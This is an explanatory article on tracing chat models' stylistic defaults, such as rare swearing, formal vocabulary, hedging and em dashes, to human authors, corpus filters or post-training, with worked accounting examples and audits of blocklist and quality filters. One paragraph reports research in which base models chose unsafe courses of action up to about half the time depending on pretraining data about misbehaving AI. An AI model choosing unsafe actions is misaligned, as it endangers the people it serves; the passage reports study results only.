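# Attributing a language model's stylistic defaults to corpus filtering, post-training or human authors

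## Three possible sources of a model's style

Chat assistants built on large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, seldom swear in casual conversation unless the user asks them to. A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, but these assistants usually swear less often than the people who wrote that text. Not swearing is a stylistic default, meaning a feature of style that a model shows when the prompt does not ask for it. Other examples are a formal vocabulary and a patterned way of hedging.

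The developers want models to avoid profanity by default. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of intended model behaviour, says the assistant should be professional and "not overly casual", with profanity only where the context clearly suits it. This rule is a guideline, the weakest kind of instruction, which context alone can override, so a request for a realistic pirate is enough to permit swearing. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude lists crude language and profanity among the behaviours that stay off until a user turns them on. The default also shows up in measurements. *When Detection Fails* (2025), a study of machine-generated social media posts, found a swearing rate of around 3.5% in its human tweets, while swearing was so rare in the models' posts that a swear word almost always meant a human had written the post.

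A model may swear rarely for any of three reasons, or a combination of them. The people who wrote its training text may rarely swear in that kind of writing. The developer may have discarded pages with swearing before training began. Or the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant may have removed the swearing. Each would produce the same polite assistant, so a developer's wish for a default does not show what produced it. A model that was already polite after its first training would satisfy OpenAI's guideline without the training meant to enforce it.

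The difference between these sources matters most when someone uses a model as evidence about people. A system that infers human norms from text, for example to judge whether a message is rude, may treat an effect of corpus filtering as a norm that people hold. It would then rate ordinary speech as rude.

### From human writing to a tuned model

Four steps lie between the people who write and the assistant that answers. First, a crawler (a program that copies pages from the public web) collects some of what people have written. It misses most private speech and messaging, so the mix of registers (the varieties of language that go with particular situations, such as chat, news or academic prose) changes before any developer makes a choice. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers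 use, held about 250 billion pages and 11 petabytes in late 2023 and was growing by 3 to 5 billion pages a month.

The developer then reduces the crawl to a pretraining corpus with corpus filters, which are rules or classifiers that decide which documents to keep. Albalak and colleagues break every filter into two parts. A utility function v(x) gives each document x a number, and a selection mechanism turns that number into a decision, often with a threshold. For instance, v(x) might be the likelihood that x is a Wikipedia article, and the rule might keep x only if v(x) > 0.9. A quality filter uses a score like this, while a blocklist filter uses a list of words. A quality filter can change style unintentionally, since text that resembles Wikipedia contains little swearing. In *Dolma*, which describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), Soldaini, Kinney and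 colleagues (2024) reported that language identification and the removal of repeated paragraphs cut their Common Crawl material from 175.1 terabytes to 27.7, before they applied quality and toxicity filters.

A base model is a model that has been pretrained on the corpus but not yet post-trained. Its rate of swearing may differ from the rate in the corpus, because the model learns imperfectly and each prompt makes some registers more likely than others.

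Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example prompts paired with the responses the developer wants. The next stage, preference optimisation, trains the model on judgements of which of two responses is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this through a reward model that learns to predict those judgements, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the judgements directly. Developers often add further reinforcement learning. A tuned model is one that has been through some or all of these stages.

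Post-training uses much less text than pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on 2.15 million conversations (about 4 billion tokens) and 270,000 preference pairs. The conversations contain less than 1% as many tokens as the pretraining text, but they may still affect style a great deal because they show the model in the one role users will see.

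### Attribution as a counterfactual

Attributing a default to a step means stating how much more or less often the feature would appear in the output if the developer changed that step and kept all the others the same. An ablation tests this directly by training models that match except for one ingredient, which is changed or removed.

Filtering a corpus can have side effects that make it harder to isolate the effect of the removed text. Tice and colleagues studied how text about AI affects a model, using a blocklist filter that flagged 9.30% of their pretraining data. If they had only deleted those documents, the filtered model would have trained on less text than the unfiltered one, and any difference between the two could have come from the quantity. They therefore resampled the remaining documents until both models had 500 billion tokens of pretraining text, which meant that the filtered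 model saw some documents more often than the unfiltered model did. A filter experiment probably can't avoid every side effect of this kind, so the best option is to choose the one that seems least likely to affect the feature being studied.

*Rewriting History* (2025) describes a way to test the counterfactual by repeating only part of the training. The researcher takes a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), edits the batches of data that came next, and repeats the training from there. This produces a "counterfactual model checkpoint" to compare with the original. The method requires the checkpoints, the data in their original order and a full specification of the training procedure. Influence functions, a family of mathematical approximations, estimate the effect of such edits without retraining.

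Authors fit the definition less well than filters or post-training do, because nobody can recreate the web with authors who swear more. Researchers can instead choose a human baseline, the human text against which they compare the model's rate, and ask how far from it a model would be with no filter and no post-training. They then attribute any remaining restraint to the authors, or to which authors the crawler collected. The authors' part is therefore a remainder that depends on the choice of baseline.

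An experiment can change a model's style without showing where the original style came from. *When Detection Fails* also reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini went back to swearing at close to the human rate after fine-tuning on tweets, although the training sample was mild enough to pass OpenAI's moderation filter. The models could evidently still swear, or could quickly learn to. But the fine-tuning added a step at the end of the pipeline and left the earlier steps unchanged, so the result does not show which of them had reduced the swearing. A model with a filtered corpus and a model with strict post-training might both pick up swearing from tweets, particularly since a tweet containing a swear word can pass moderation.

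### An accounting identity

Without any counterfactual runs, one can still measure the feature's rate r at each stage and see where it falls. The five rates obey an identity:

log(r_tuned / r_human) = log(r_crawl / r_human) + log(r_corpus / r_crawl) + log(r_base / r_corpus) + log(r_tuned / r_base)

The equation holds for any positive numbers because each intermediate rate appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, and so cancels. Taking the logarithm turns the product of ratios into a sum, so each step can be assigned a share of the total.

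In this invented example, the human baseline has 40 swear words per 10,000 words, the crawl has 20, the filtered corpus has 5, the base model's output has 4 and the tuned model's output has 0.1.

| Step | Rate before | Rate after | Factor of the fall | Share of the log ratio | Share of the words lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human to crawl | 40 | 20 | 2 | 11.6% | 50.1% |
| Crawl to corpus | 20 | 5 | 4 | 23.1% | 37.6% |
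| Corpus to base model | 5 | 4 | 1.25 | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| Base to tuned model | 4 | 0.1 | 40 | 61.6% | 9.8% |
| Whole pipeline | 40 | 0.1 | 400 | 100% | 100% |

Sw
ear words become 400 times rarer overall (2 × 4 × 1.25 × 40 = 400). Post-training accounts for more than three fifths of the fall on a log scale, but for less than a tenth of the swear words that disappear from every 10,000, because half of them have gone before the developer does anything. Both columns are correct. The log scale measures how many times rarer a feature became at each step, which is usually what people mean when they remark on an assistant's politeness, while a plain difference identifies the step at which most of the swear words disappeared.

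The log scale works poorly near zero. If the tuned model never swears in the sample, the last ratio has no logarithm. At a rate of 0.1 per 10,000 words, a million words of output would contain about ten swear words, so a few more or fewer by chance would noticeably change the largest factor in the table.

### Overdetermination and the two-by-two design

In the table, the filter has a factor of 4. But suppose post-training would bring the rate to 0.1 whatever the corpus. Without the filter, the base model would train on text with 20 swear words per 10,000 and produce 16, if it fell short of its corpus by the same factor of 1.25. Post-training would then lower the rate to 0.1, the same as with the filter. By the counterfactual definition, the filter contributed nothing to the tuned model's low rate of swearing. The identity is still true, but it only shows how much the rate fell at each step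 the developer took, not what would have happened if the developer had done something else.

Attribution is hard here because the effect is overdetermined, which means that more causes are present than are needed to produce it. The filter alone would lower the rate from 16 to 4, and post-training alone would lower it at least that far. A stricter filter would make the problem worse. If it could lower the rate to 0.1 by itself, removing only the filter or only post-training would change nothing. A researcher who tried one removal at a time would then conclude that neither had any effect, although removing both would raise the rate 160-fold.

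Overdetermination is one form of interaction, where the effect of one step depends on whether another is present. To detect it a researcher needs all four combinations of filter and post-training. For the running example, again with invented rates per 10,000 words, they are:

| | Without post-training | With post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Without filter | 16 | 0.1 |
| With filter | 4 | 0.1 |

The filter cuts the rate by a factor of 4 in the base model and by a factor of 1 (no change) in the tuned one, comparing down the columns. Post-training cuts it by a factor of 160 without the filter and 40 with it, comparing across the rows. The two filter effects differ by a factor of 4, as do the two post-training effects, and this shared factor is the interaction.

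*Representation and Model Contributions on Small Molecular Benchmarks* (2026), which applies the same design to prediction models in chemistry, reduces each factor to one number by averaging its two effects, because neither order of making the changes is more correct. Averaged on the log scale, the effect of the filter here is a factor of 2 and that of post-training a factor of 80, which together make up the table's whole fall from 16 to 0.1. But a factor of 2 describes neither model, since removing the filter quadruples the base model's swearing and doesn't change the tuned model's. To avoid being misled by such averages, the chemistry study ranks one factor above the other only when the gap between their averages exceeds the size of the interaction. Here the gap is 1.6 in base-10 logarithms and the interaction is 0.6, so post-training has the larger effect whichever step one changes first.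 With the stricter filter the averages tie, so the two factors can't be ranked.

The choice of scale can determine whether there is an interaction. If the tuned model's rates were 0.4 without the filter and 0.1 with it, the filter would cut swearing to a quarter in both the base and tuned models, so there would be no interaction on a logarithmic scale. There would be one in plain counts, because the filter would remove 12 swear words per 10,000 from the base model and 0.3 from the tuned one.

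The design requires many training runs, and there are two obvious ways to reduce the number. One is to make several interventions in a single run. According to *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), this works only if the outcome of each experiment has the same distribution whether or not the others are part of the run. Experiments with separate outcomes may meet this condition. A filter and a round of post-training that both affect the rate of swearing cannot, so they need separate runs. The other way is to leave out some combinations, which matters more when a pipeline has several filters, because each extra switch doubles the number of models to train. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested five switches in small language models using 16 of the 32 possible combinations, each trained twice. Leaving out combinations makes the results somewhat harder to interpret, because the measured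 effect of one switch then includes any joint effect of the other four.

Interactions do occur in real models, though the clearest case concerns conduct, not style. Tice and colleagues gave their models questions with one safe and one unsafe course of action. Base models chose the unsafe course 45% of the time when trained on an unfiltered corpus, 31% when text about AI was filtered out, and 51% when extra documents about misbehaving AI systems were added. After identical post-training, the differences were smaller, and the model trained on the extra documents now chose the unsafe course less often than the unfiltered one. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports a similar reversal for toxic language, using prompting and steering at the time of use instead of fine-tuning. An experiment that tests a filter only on the base model can therefore be wrong about even the direction of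 its effect on an assistant.

Few researchers can test all four combinations of filtering and post-training, with each present or absent, on a model that people use. Soldaini and colleagues observed in 2024 that commercial developers rarely detail their data, and that even open models are often released without it. When a developer releases both a base model and its tuned version, outsiders can examine the two combinations that include the filter. The two without it require a second pretraining run, which took Tice and colleagues about 20,000 H100 processor-hours for each of their fairly small models, and one of them also requires the developer's own post-training. A filter ablation on base models measures the filter's effect before post-training, and comparing a released base model with its tuned version measures the effect of post-training with the filter in place. Neither measures how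 filtering and post-training interact.

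## What counts as ordinary human usage

Calling a model "more formal than people" has no definite meaning without a human baseline, because the same person writes more formally in a job application than in a message to a friend. The baseline has to specify a population, a register (the kind of situation), a period and a medium (speech or writing), and any of these choices can determine whether a model looks abnormal.

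### Swearing in speech and in writing

Love (2021), in *Swearing in informal spoken English*, counted uses of 16 swear words in two collections of transcribed British conversation, from 1994 and 2014. The rate fell from 1,822 to 1,320 per million words, according to Aston University (2021), where Love worked. Usage fell by more than a quarter even within one country and one register. Men and women also swore at different rates, though De Gruyter's *Exploring Expletives* (2021) reports that the gap has narrowed. The most common swear word changed from "bloody" to the f-word, so a word list that suits one decade may miss much of the swearing in another.

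Whether people are speaking or writing makes a much larger difference. One form of the f-word is about 20 times more frequent in speech than in writing, according to word lists from the British National Corpus presented by ICAME, an organisation of corpus linguists. A single word can't establish the ratio for all swear words, but if the same ratio held, British writing of the 1990s would have had about 0.9 swear words per 10,000 words. That figure would be an average over news, fiction and academic prose, which probably differ a good deal.

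Social media seems closer to conversation. The study of machine-generated posts discussed earlier gave a swearing rate of about 3.5% for human tweets. If this means 3.5% of tweets contain one swear word, and a tweet has about 20 words, the rate is roughly 17.5 swear words per 10,000 words.

The tuned model in the invented example of the previous section swore 0.1 times per 10,000 words. Its restraint looks very different against each of these baselines:

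| Human baseline | Swear words per 10,000 words | How many times rarer in the model |
|---|---|---|
| British conversation, 1994 | 18.2 | 182 |
| British conversation, 2014 | 13.2 | 132 |
| Tweets (rough estimate) | 17.5 | 175 |
| British writing, 1990s (rough estimate) | 0.9 | 9 |

The baseline also changes the share of the fall attributed to each step. The invented example started from a human rate of 40, and post-training accounted for 62% of the fall on the log scale. If the baseline is instead the 2014 conversation rate of 13.2, post-training accounts for 76% for the same model and training. The step from people to crawl now raises the rate from 13.2 to 20, so the authors and the crawler no longer explain any of the fall.

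### Biber's feature profiles

Formality, unlike swearing, is a pattern across many features. The linguist Douglas Biber described a way to measure such patterns in *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988). A program counts 67 lexical and grammatical features in each text, including past-tense verbs, attributive adjectives and nominalisations (nouns such as "decision" that come from verbs or adjectives). Biber applied this to 23 registers and found six groups of features that tend to rise and fall together, which he called dimensions. A text's score on a dimension is a weighted sum of its feature counts.

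The first dimension runs from "involved" language, typical of conversation, to "informational" language, typical of academic prose. Another separates narrative from non-narrative text. A register has a score on each dimension instead of a single degree of formality, so researchers can ask on which dimensions a model's text differs from it.

Registers differ even in features that seem rule-governed, such as punctuation. BYU Editing Research's *punctuation changes based on genre* (2023) summarises the results of Sun and Wang's *Frequency distributions of punctuation marks in English* (2018), which compared five registers. Academic writing had the fewest full stops and the most semicolons and parentheses, while fiction had the most full stops. A model's frequent use of semicolons could therefore be normal in a journal article but odd in a short story.

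### Seven models in five registers

Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, used Biber's 67 features to compare seven tuned models with people. They collected human texts written before the release of ChatGPT from five registers: transcribed British conversation, introductions to computational linguistics papers, wikiHow instructions, stories from a Reddit writing forum and BBC news. For each of 600 human texts per register, they gave the models a description of the situation, such as the title and abstract of a paper or the ages and relationship of the speakers, and asked for a text to fit. The prompts contained none of the original text, so the models had to infer the appropriate style. Texts were about 400 words long.

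To compare the two sets of texts, they used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Each text becomes a point with 67 coordinates, one per feature. A function then gives every pair of points a similarity, close to 1 if the texts have nearly the same profile and close to 0 if they are very different. The squared discrepancy is:

MMD² = (average similarity of two human texts) + (average similarity of two model texts) − 2 × (average similarity of a human text and a model text)

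If the model's texts have the same profiles in the same proportions as the human texts, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. The result grows as the mixed pairs become less alike than the unmixed ones. This measure detects differences that comparing average rates would miss. Suppose half of all human stories had no contractions and the other half had 20 per 1,000 words, while every model story had 10. The average rates would be equal, but no model story would have the same rate as any human story.

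Even two random samples of human text differ a little. Nieth and colleagues measured this difference by repeatedly drawing pairs of human samples, and the upper end of its 95% range was about 0.0025 in every register. All seven models differed from human text by more than that in all five registers. Adding up to three human examples to the prompt reduced the difference in some cases but brought no model within the human range.

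The ranking of the models depended on the register. The Qwen 3 models came closest to human usage in conversation, fiction and news, and Apertus 70B came closest in academic prose and instructions. Size alone did not determine the ranking, since Qwen 3 8B did well against models several times larger.

The ranking probably changes because people adapt to each register more fully than the models do. All the models used longer words than people in every register, and nearly all used more nominalisations. They used ordinary nouns more often than people did in conversation, fiction and instructions, but less often in academic prose, which suggests that their noun use varies less between registers than people's does. A habit like this puts a model further from human usage in some registers than in others. Because these habits were similar within a model family but differed between families, the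 family closest to human usage can also change with the register, which an average over all five registers would hide.

The conversation results need some caution because the human texts are transcripts of real speech, while the models had to write a conversation. A person given the same task would probably leave out many of the hesitations and repetitions of real talk, and might also look abnormal compared with the transcripts. A simple classifier using the 67 features distinguished human from model text with 98.8% accuracy in conversation and 92.0% in wikiHow, and some of that difference may come from comparing writing with speech. A baseline of human-written dialogue would separate the effect of writing rather than speaking from the effect of human or model authorship.

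The study shows that tuned models differ from people, but its design can't show which stage of training made them differ. Nieth and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning contributes, partly because Apertus, which was fine-tuned on about 4 million examples, was closer to people in four of the five registers than Llama 3.3, which was fine-tuned on over 10 million. This is weak evidence, since the two models also differ in architecture, pretraining and preference optimisation. Comparing a base model with its tuned version is a better test, and Reinhart and colleagues did this with Llama.

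### "Must" against "have to"

*The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, examined the narrower choice of how writers express obligation. The researchers counted seven expressions, including "must", "should", "have to" and "need to", in human and model texts of the same kinds. Some comparisons used existing collections of text. For others, the researchers gave GPT-4o 150 prompts that Reddit users had written stories for and 150 essay prompts that school students had answered.

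GPT-4o used expressions of obligation less often than people did in both stories and essays. Its stories had 7.6 per 10,000 words, compared with 25.7 in the human stories, and its essays had 25.3, compared with 52.9 in the students' essays. The human rate in *New York Times* narratives was 13.5. GPT-4o's essays would therefore appear to overuse these expressions compared with newspaper narratives, but to underuse them by about half compared with the students' essays. The students' rate is also specific to teenagers arguing a case in a timed test.

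Usage varied widely around these averages. Most of GPT-4o's stories and many of the human ones contained none of the seven expressions, and the human story had the higher rate in only 54.7% of pairs. Much of the gap in the averages comes from people who used these expressions very often.

Hart and colleagues argue that models reproduce the norms of the formal, edited prose in their training data and underuse more colloquial forms. The rates for individual expressions, averaged over the *New York Times* narratives and a collection of answers to questions, give this account some support:

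| Expression | Human rate per 10,000 words | Model rate per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| have to | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| had to | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| should | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| must | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| need to | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| can't | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| cannot | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The pair "can't" and "cannot" best fits a preference for formal expressions, because the two mean the same and differ mainly in formality. "Must" and "have to" also fit in these two collections. But in the Reddit stories, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both underused "must" and "need to" as well, which such a preference would not predict. In the school essays, GPT-4o used "need to" 0.3 times per 10,000 words, compared with 7.7 for the students. The models also underused "should", even though it suits formal prose.

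If models had learned the norms of published prose, the expressions they use at close to human rates should be those that became more common in printed books between 1960 and 2019. The correlation was in the opposite direction for the seven expressions of obligation (r = −0.31), and in the predicted direction but weak for nine negative forms (r = 0.26). With so few expressions, neither correlation is much evidence either way, and Hart and colleagues say that their account is "not the whole story".

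They also looked for the year between 1920 and 2022 in which American books came closest to each overall rate. The nearest year was 1979 for both GPT-4o's stories (7.6) and its newspaper-style narratives (9.9). If the rate in books changes gradually, the most likely explanation is that it was lowest in 1979 and that both model rates are at or below that low. GPT-4o would then be using fewer expressions of obligation than printed books do.

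A general reluctance to press obligations on people might explain these exceptions better, and post-training could produce that reluctance. Hart and colleagues accept that post-training may contribute. They found the same shortfall in personal advice from eleven models, which used the expressions 13.0 to 23.1 times per 10,000 words, against 47.9 for human advisers. The shortfall recurs across developers, and they take this as a sign that it comes from the kind of text all the models learned from. But developers also have similar aims in post-training, so either source could explain the recurrence.

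### Prompts that ask for no style

A prompt can suggest a register even when it does not ask for a style. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five tuned models pairs of countries and asked, for example, which had the more interesting culture or the higher life expectancy. The models reasoned in writing before choosing. In four versions of the task, the reasoning was for a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog. The fifth version, which they called neutral, contained only the question. They mainly studied whether the choices changed, but they also analysed the style of the reasoning, about half a billion tokens in total.

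The neutral prompts produced formal prose. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the vocabulary of the neutral version differed from that of the news version by 0.07 to 0.12, while the video blog version differed from both by 0.18 to 0.30. Contractions were five to ten times more common in the Reddit and video blog versions than in the neutral one. Hedges such as "perhaps" and "might" were most common in the neutral version, reaching 1.81% of words when the question was about life expectancy.

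A default therefore depends on both the model and the set of prompts. A formality result from bare questions about countries might not hold for small talk. The level of hedging may also reflect the task. All five versions told the model to pick a winner and never to call the countries equal, and an instruction to be decisive where the evidence is thin might well produce more hedging. But this shared instruction can't explain the differences between the versions.

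These figures don't show that models hedge more than people, because nobody collected human answers to the same questions. Yao and Liu (2025), as summarised by Hart and colleagues, found that ChatGPT used significantly fewer hedges than human authors in academic book reviews. Both results can be true, because a model may hedge more when answering a bare question than when writing a video script, and still hedge less than a cautious academic. To show that a model's hedging is excessive, researchers would need to count the same words in its text and in human text written for the same purpose.

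### Em dashes and old books

A feature that is unusual today can be ordinary human usage from another period. Goedecke, in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, proposes this as the reason many chat assistants use the em dash so often. He hypothesizes that developers ran short of high-quality text and began to scan printed books, many from the late 1800s and early 1900s, when authors used more dashes. If so, the dashes come from human authors, but the developers' selection gave those authors more weight than they have in present-day English.

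Goedecke's evidence is mostly about timing. GPT-3.5, which powered ChatGPT at its release in November 2022, did not overuse em dashes, while GPT-4o, from 2024, used about ten times as many. Court filings show that Anthropic began scanning books in February 2024, and Goedecke assumes that OpenAI did something similar. He also cites a study of punctuation which found that dashes peaked at about 0.35% of the word count in 1860, compared with 0.25% to 0.275% in recent decades.

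These numbers are too small to explain the effect. Even a model that learned only from books of 1860, and copied their average rate exactly, would use at most 1.4 times as many dashes as modern prose. Old books could explain a tenfold increase only if GPT-3.5 had used dashes at far below the modern human rate, and even then ordinary modern prose would be enough to explain most of the increase. The hypothesis could still be right if the scanned books had far more dashes than the average for their time, or if later training amplified a small initial excess.

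Goedecke also acknowledges that he does not know when OpenAI began scanning books, or whether the scanned books were older than the pirated ones that developers had used before. He wonders why models would pick up the punctuation of *Moby-Dick* without the rest of its style. Post-training is a rival explanation, and Goedecke recalls an interview in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had added more em dashes because people liked them. Goedecke thought old books might explain why users found it so hard to make models stop using em dashes. But Aspinall reports in *The Em Dash* that Altman announced in November 2025 that ChatGPT would respect requests to stop, so later changes could still affect the habit.

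The choice of population also affects how much there is to explain. Goedecke argues that nobody would notice the dashes if models used them as often as people do, but most people are not published authors. In a YouGov survey described by the blog (Roughly) Daily, American adults ranked dashes among the punctuation marks they used least. A model that used dashes as often as modern books do could therefore still stand out in an email or a chat. Testing the hypothesis itself would require knowing whether base models overuse dashes before post-training, and whether they would do so without the old books.

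## What corpus filters remove

A human baseline describes what people write, but a model trains only on the part that passes the developer's filters. In the first section's invented pipeline, filtering cut the rate of swearing to a quarter. Real filters may have a larger or smaller effect. They can also change features their designers never considered, because swearing, slang and contractions tend to occur in the same documents.

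### How a filter decides on a document

The best-known blocklist filter belongs to C4, a corpus drawn from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that the filter discards any document containing a word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocompletions, so it includes "sex" and "porn" as well as swear words and slurs. Context has no effect, so the filter discards a medical page that mentions sex once, just as it discards a pornographic one.

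Long documents are more likely to be removed because one match is enough. If a listed word turned up at random once in every 2,000 words of ordinary prose, a 200-word page would have about a 90% chance of being kept, and a 4,000-word page about a 14% chance. Some developers avoid this by filtering on the proportion of listed words. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German model for mobile phones, used the German and English versions of the same list but discarded a text only if the ratio of profane words exceeded a threshold, so a long article with one swear word would probably pass.

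A toxicity classifier learns from labelled examples instead of a list. For the Dolma corpus, Soldaini and colleagues trained two classifiers, one for hate and one for "NSFW" content, on a public collection of comments labelled for toxicity. They split each web page into sentences, scored each sentence from 0 to 1, and deleted those above a threshold. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the content, and a threshold of 0.0004 removed 29.1% to 34.9%. They chose 0.4 to keep enough text, although the lower threshold generally gave better benchmark results.

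A toxicity filter that removes individual sentences can shift register in two ways. If the labellers marked informal comments as toxic more often than formal ones, the classifier will learn to treat informality itself as a sign of toxicity. And because the filter keeps the rest of the page, a forum argument may enter the corpus without its rude sentences, so the model learns from a politer conversation than the one people had.

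A quality classifier scores a document by its resemblance to chosen reference texts. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the one that OpenAI used for GPT-3. They took 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a collection of books and OpenWebText (pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted) as examples of high quality, and 240 million words of unfiltered Common Crawl as the contrast. They then trained a logistic regression to tell the two groups apart from the words and short phrases in each document:

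score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x measures how often a word or phrase occurs in the document. Training sets the constant b and the weights w. The weights are positive for phrases typical of the reference texts and negative for phrases typical of the general web. The rebuilt classifier classified 91.7% of the test documents correctly.

OpenAI sampled documents for GPT-3 according to their scores instead of using a fixed threshold. A document full of slang will probably contain few phrases with positive weights, since the reference texts are mostly edited prose. Gururangan and colleagues found that, despite OpenWebText's origin on Reddit, 1% of its websites supplied 75% of its documents, with the BBC and the *Guardian* supplying the most.

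### The selection formula

How much a filter changes a corpus depends on how often it keeps documents with a feature, compared with documents in general. Bayes' rule gives the share of documents with the feature after filtering:

P(feature | kept) = P(kept | feature) × P(feature) / P(kept)

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 documents contain swearing, and a filter keeps 10% of those and 90% of the rest.

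| | With swearing | Without swearing | All documents | Share with swearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Proportion kept | 10% | 90% | 74% | |
| After the filter | 20 | 720 | 740 | 2.7% |

The formula gives the same result: 0.10 × 0.20 / 0.74 = 0.027. The filter affects this share only through the ratio between the two proportions it keeps. A filter that kept 2% of the documents with swearing and 8% of the others would leave 74 documents instead of 740, but 2.7% of them would still contain swearing. The amount a filter removes is therefore a poor guide to how far it shifts style.

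A filter that responds only to swearing can also change how common other features are. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 documents are chatty in tone, and 150 of these are among the 200 with swearing. The filter keeps 15 of the 150 chatty documents with swearing and 135 of the 150 without it. The chatty share therefore falls from 30% to about 20% (150 of the 740 documents kept).

Someone who has only the filtered corpus can't work out how common a feature was before filtering. If 2.7% of the remaining documents contain swearing, the original share could have been 20%, with a filter nine times more likely to keep a document without swearing than one with it. It could also have been 50% with a filter 36 times more likely to do so, or 2.7% with a filter that ignores swearing. Knowing this ratio is normally enough to calculate the original share, but not if the filter removes every document with the feature,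 as C4's does for its listed words. The filtered corpus then contains no such documents, whether the original share was 1% or 60%. An auditor needs the discarded documents, or has to run the filter again on text from before filtering.

Most pipelines contain several filters, and their effects can compound. Soldaini and colleagues found that their quality filters, content filters and deduplication overlapped very little in the text they removed. If two filters act independently on documents with and without swearing, their ratios multiply, so a second filter that was twice as likely to keep a clean document as one with swearing would raise the ratio from 9 to 18.

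### What the C4 blocklist took with it

Dodge and colleagues could audit C4 because they rebuilt it with and without the blocklist, leaving every other rule in place. The version without the blocklist had 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens, and the final version had 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens, so the list removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. Removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, against 430 for those that stayed. This is expected when a single match removes a document, because longer documents have more chances to match. Pages with a lot of sexual content may also be longer than average for other reasons.

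The researchers sorted a random 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine and health, or law and politics. Documents that mentioned sexual orientations were especially likely to be removed. When the researchers read 50 of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", they judged 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual.

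A model trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, and on census data about those places, estimated the dialect of each document. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English.

The blocklist explains only part of why African American English is so rare in C4, where it accounts for 0.07% of the final documents. The audit gives both survival rates, so the selection formula can recover the share before the blocklist as 0.07% × 0.924 / 0.58, or about 0.11%. The blocklist cut the share by more than a third, but the share was already tiny. The crawler may have found little African American English, C4's other rules may have removed some, or the dialect model may have failed to detect it.

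The dialect model often mislabels web pages. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language (another name for the same variety) in 12 open corpora, annotators checked C4 documents that the model had assigned to the variety. They found features of it in 44.7% of the documents to which the model gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those above 0.9. Many of the documents without these features were lists of search terms or of artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. Some of the 42% that Dodge and colleagues measured may therefore be pages about rap, which could contain words on the blocklist in song titles and lyrics.

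A second test in *Data Caricatures* depended less on vocabulary. A program looked for 17 grammatical constructions, including the habitual "be" in "he be driving", and all were less frequent after blocklist filtering. The omission of "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most frequent construction before filtering and far less prominent afterwards. This supports the direction of the earlier finding but doesn't confirm the 42% figure.

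The list was less thorough at removing swearing itself. The annotators considered 28.9% of the remaining African American Language texts inappropriate for a model to generate, and many of these contained listed words that were respelled ("fuk") or had asterisks in place of letters. A model trained on C4 could still learn where people swear, and might also learn to censor the words.

### Resemblance to news and Wikipedia

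A quality classifier has no list to inspect, so Gururangan and colleagues tested theirs on writing whose origin they knew. They collected 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 US high schools and matched each school to public data about its area. These articles scored lower on the whole than professional news. In 10,000 opinion pieces, the researchers estimated how much each characteristic changed the score, which runs from 0 to 1, with the others held constant:

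| Characteristic of the article | Change in quality score |
|---|---|
| Entirely about Trump and the election, instead of food | +0.35 |
| Entirely about sport, instead of food | +0.25 |
| Twice as long | +0.09 |
| Contains "I", "you" or another first- or second-person pronoun | −0.05 |

The last row is the most direct evidence of a shift in register, because such pronouns are typical of the involved, conversational end of Biber's first dimension. The effect is smaller than that of doubling the length, and much smaller than that of the topic. Together, all the characteristics explained about a third of the variation in scores.

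The result was similar for 12,100 essays from an English test for non-native speakers. The quality score correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (r = 0.12) but depended heavily on the essay question. The highest scores, by a wide margin, went to essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are. Essays on whether to travel in a group, which tended to draw on personal experience, were near the bottom. The classifier also scored prize-winning plays and poetry lower than prize-winning non-fiction. Because plays consist of dialogue, their lower scores would also make a filtered corpus less conversational.

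The area a school served made a smaller difference. With other factors held constant, a school in an entirely rural county scored about 0.07 lower than one in an entirely urban county, and a doubling of local house prices added 0.01. These and the other school characteristics explained 14% of the variation between schools. Accuracy seems not to have affected the score, since articles from reliable and unreliable news sites did not differ significantly in score.

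In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) expected quality filters to favour organisations over individuals, because organisations can pay editors. They took 10.3 million websites with a page about their creator, and used these pages to work out whether each site belonged to a person or an organisation, what it was about and where it came from. Then they tested another page from each site with six quality filters and four language detectors, which developers use to keep only English text.

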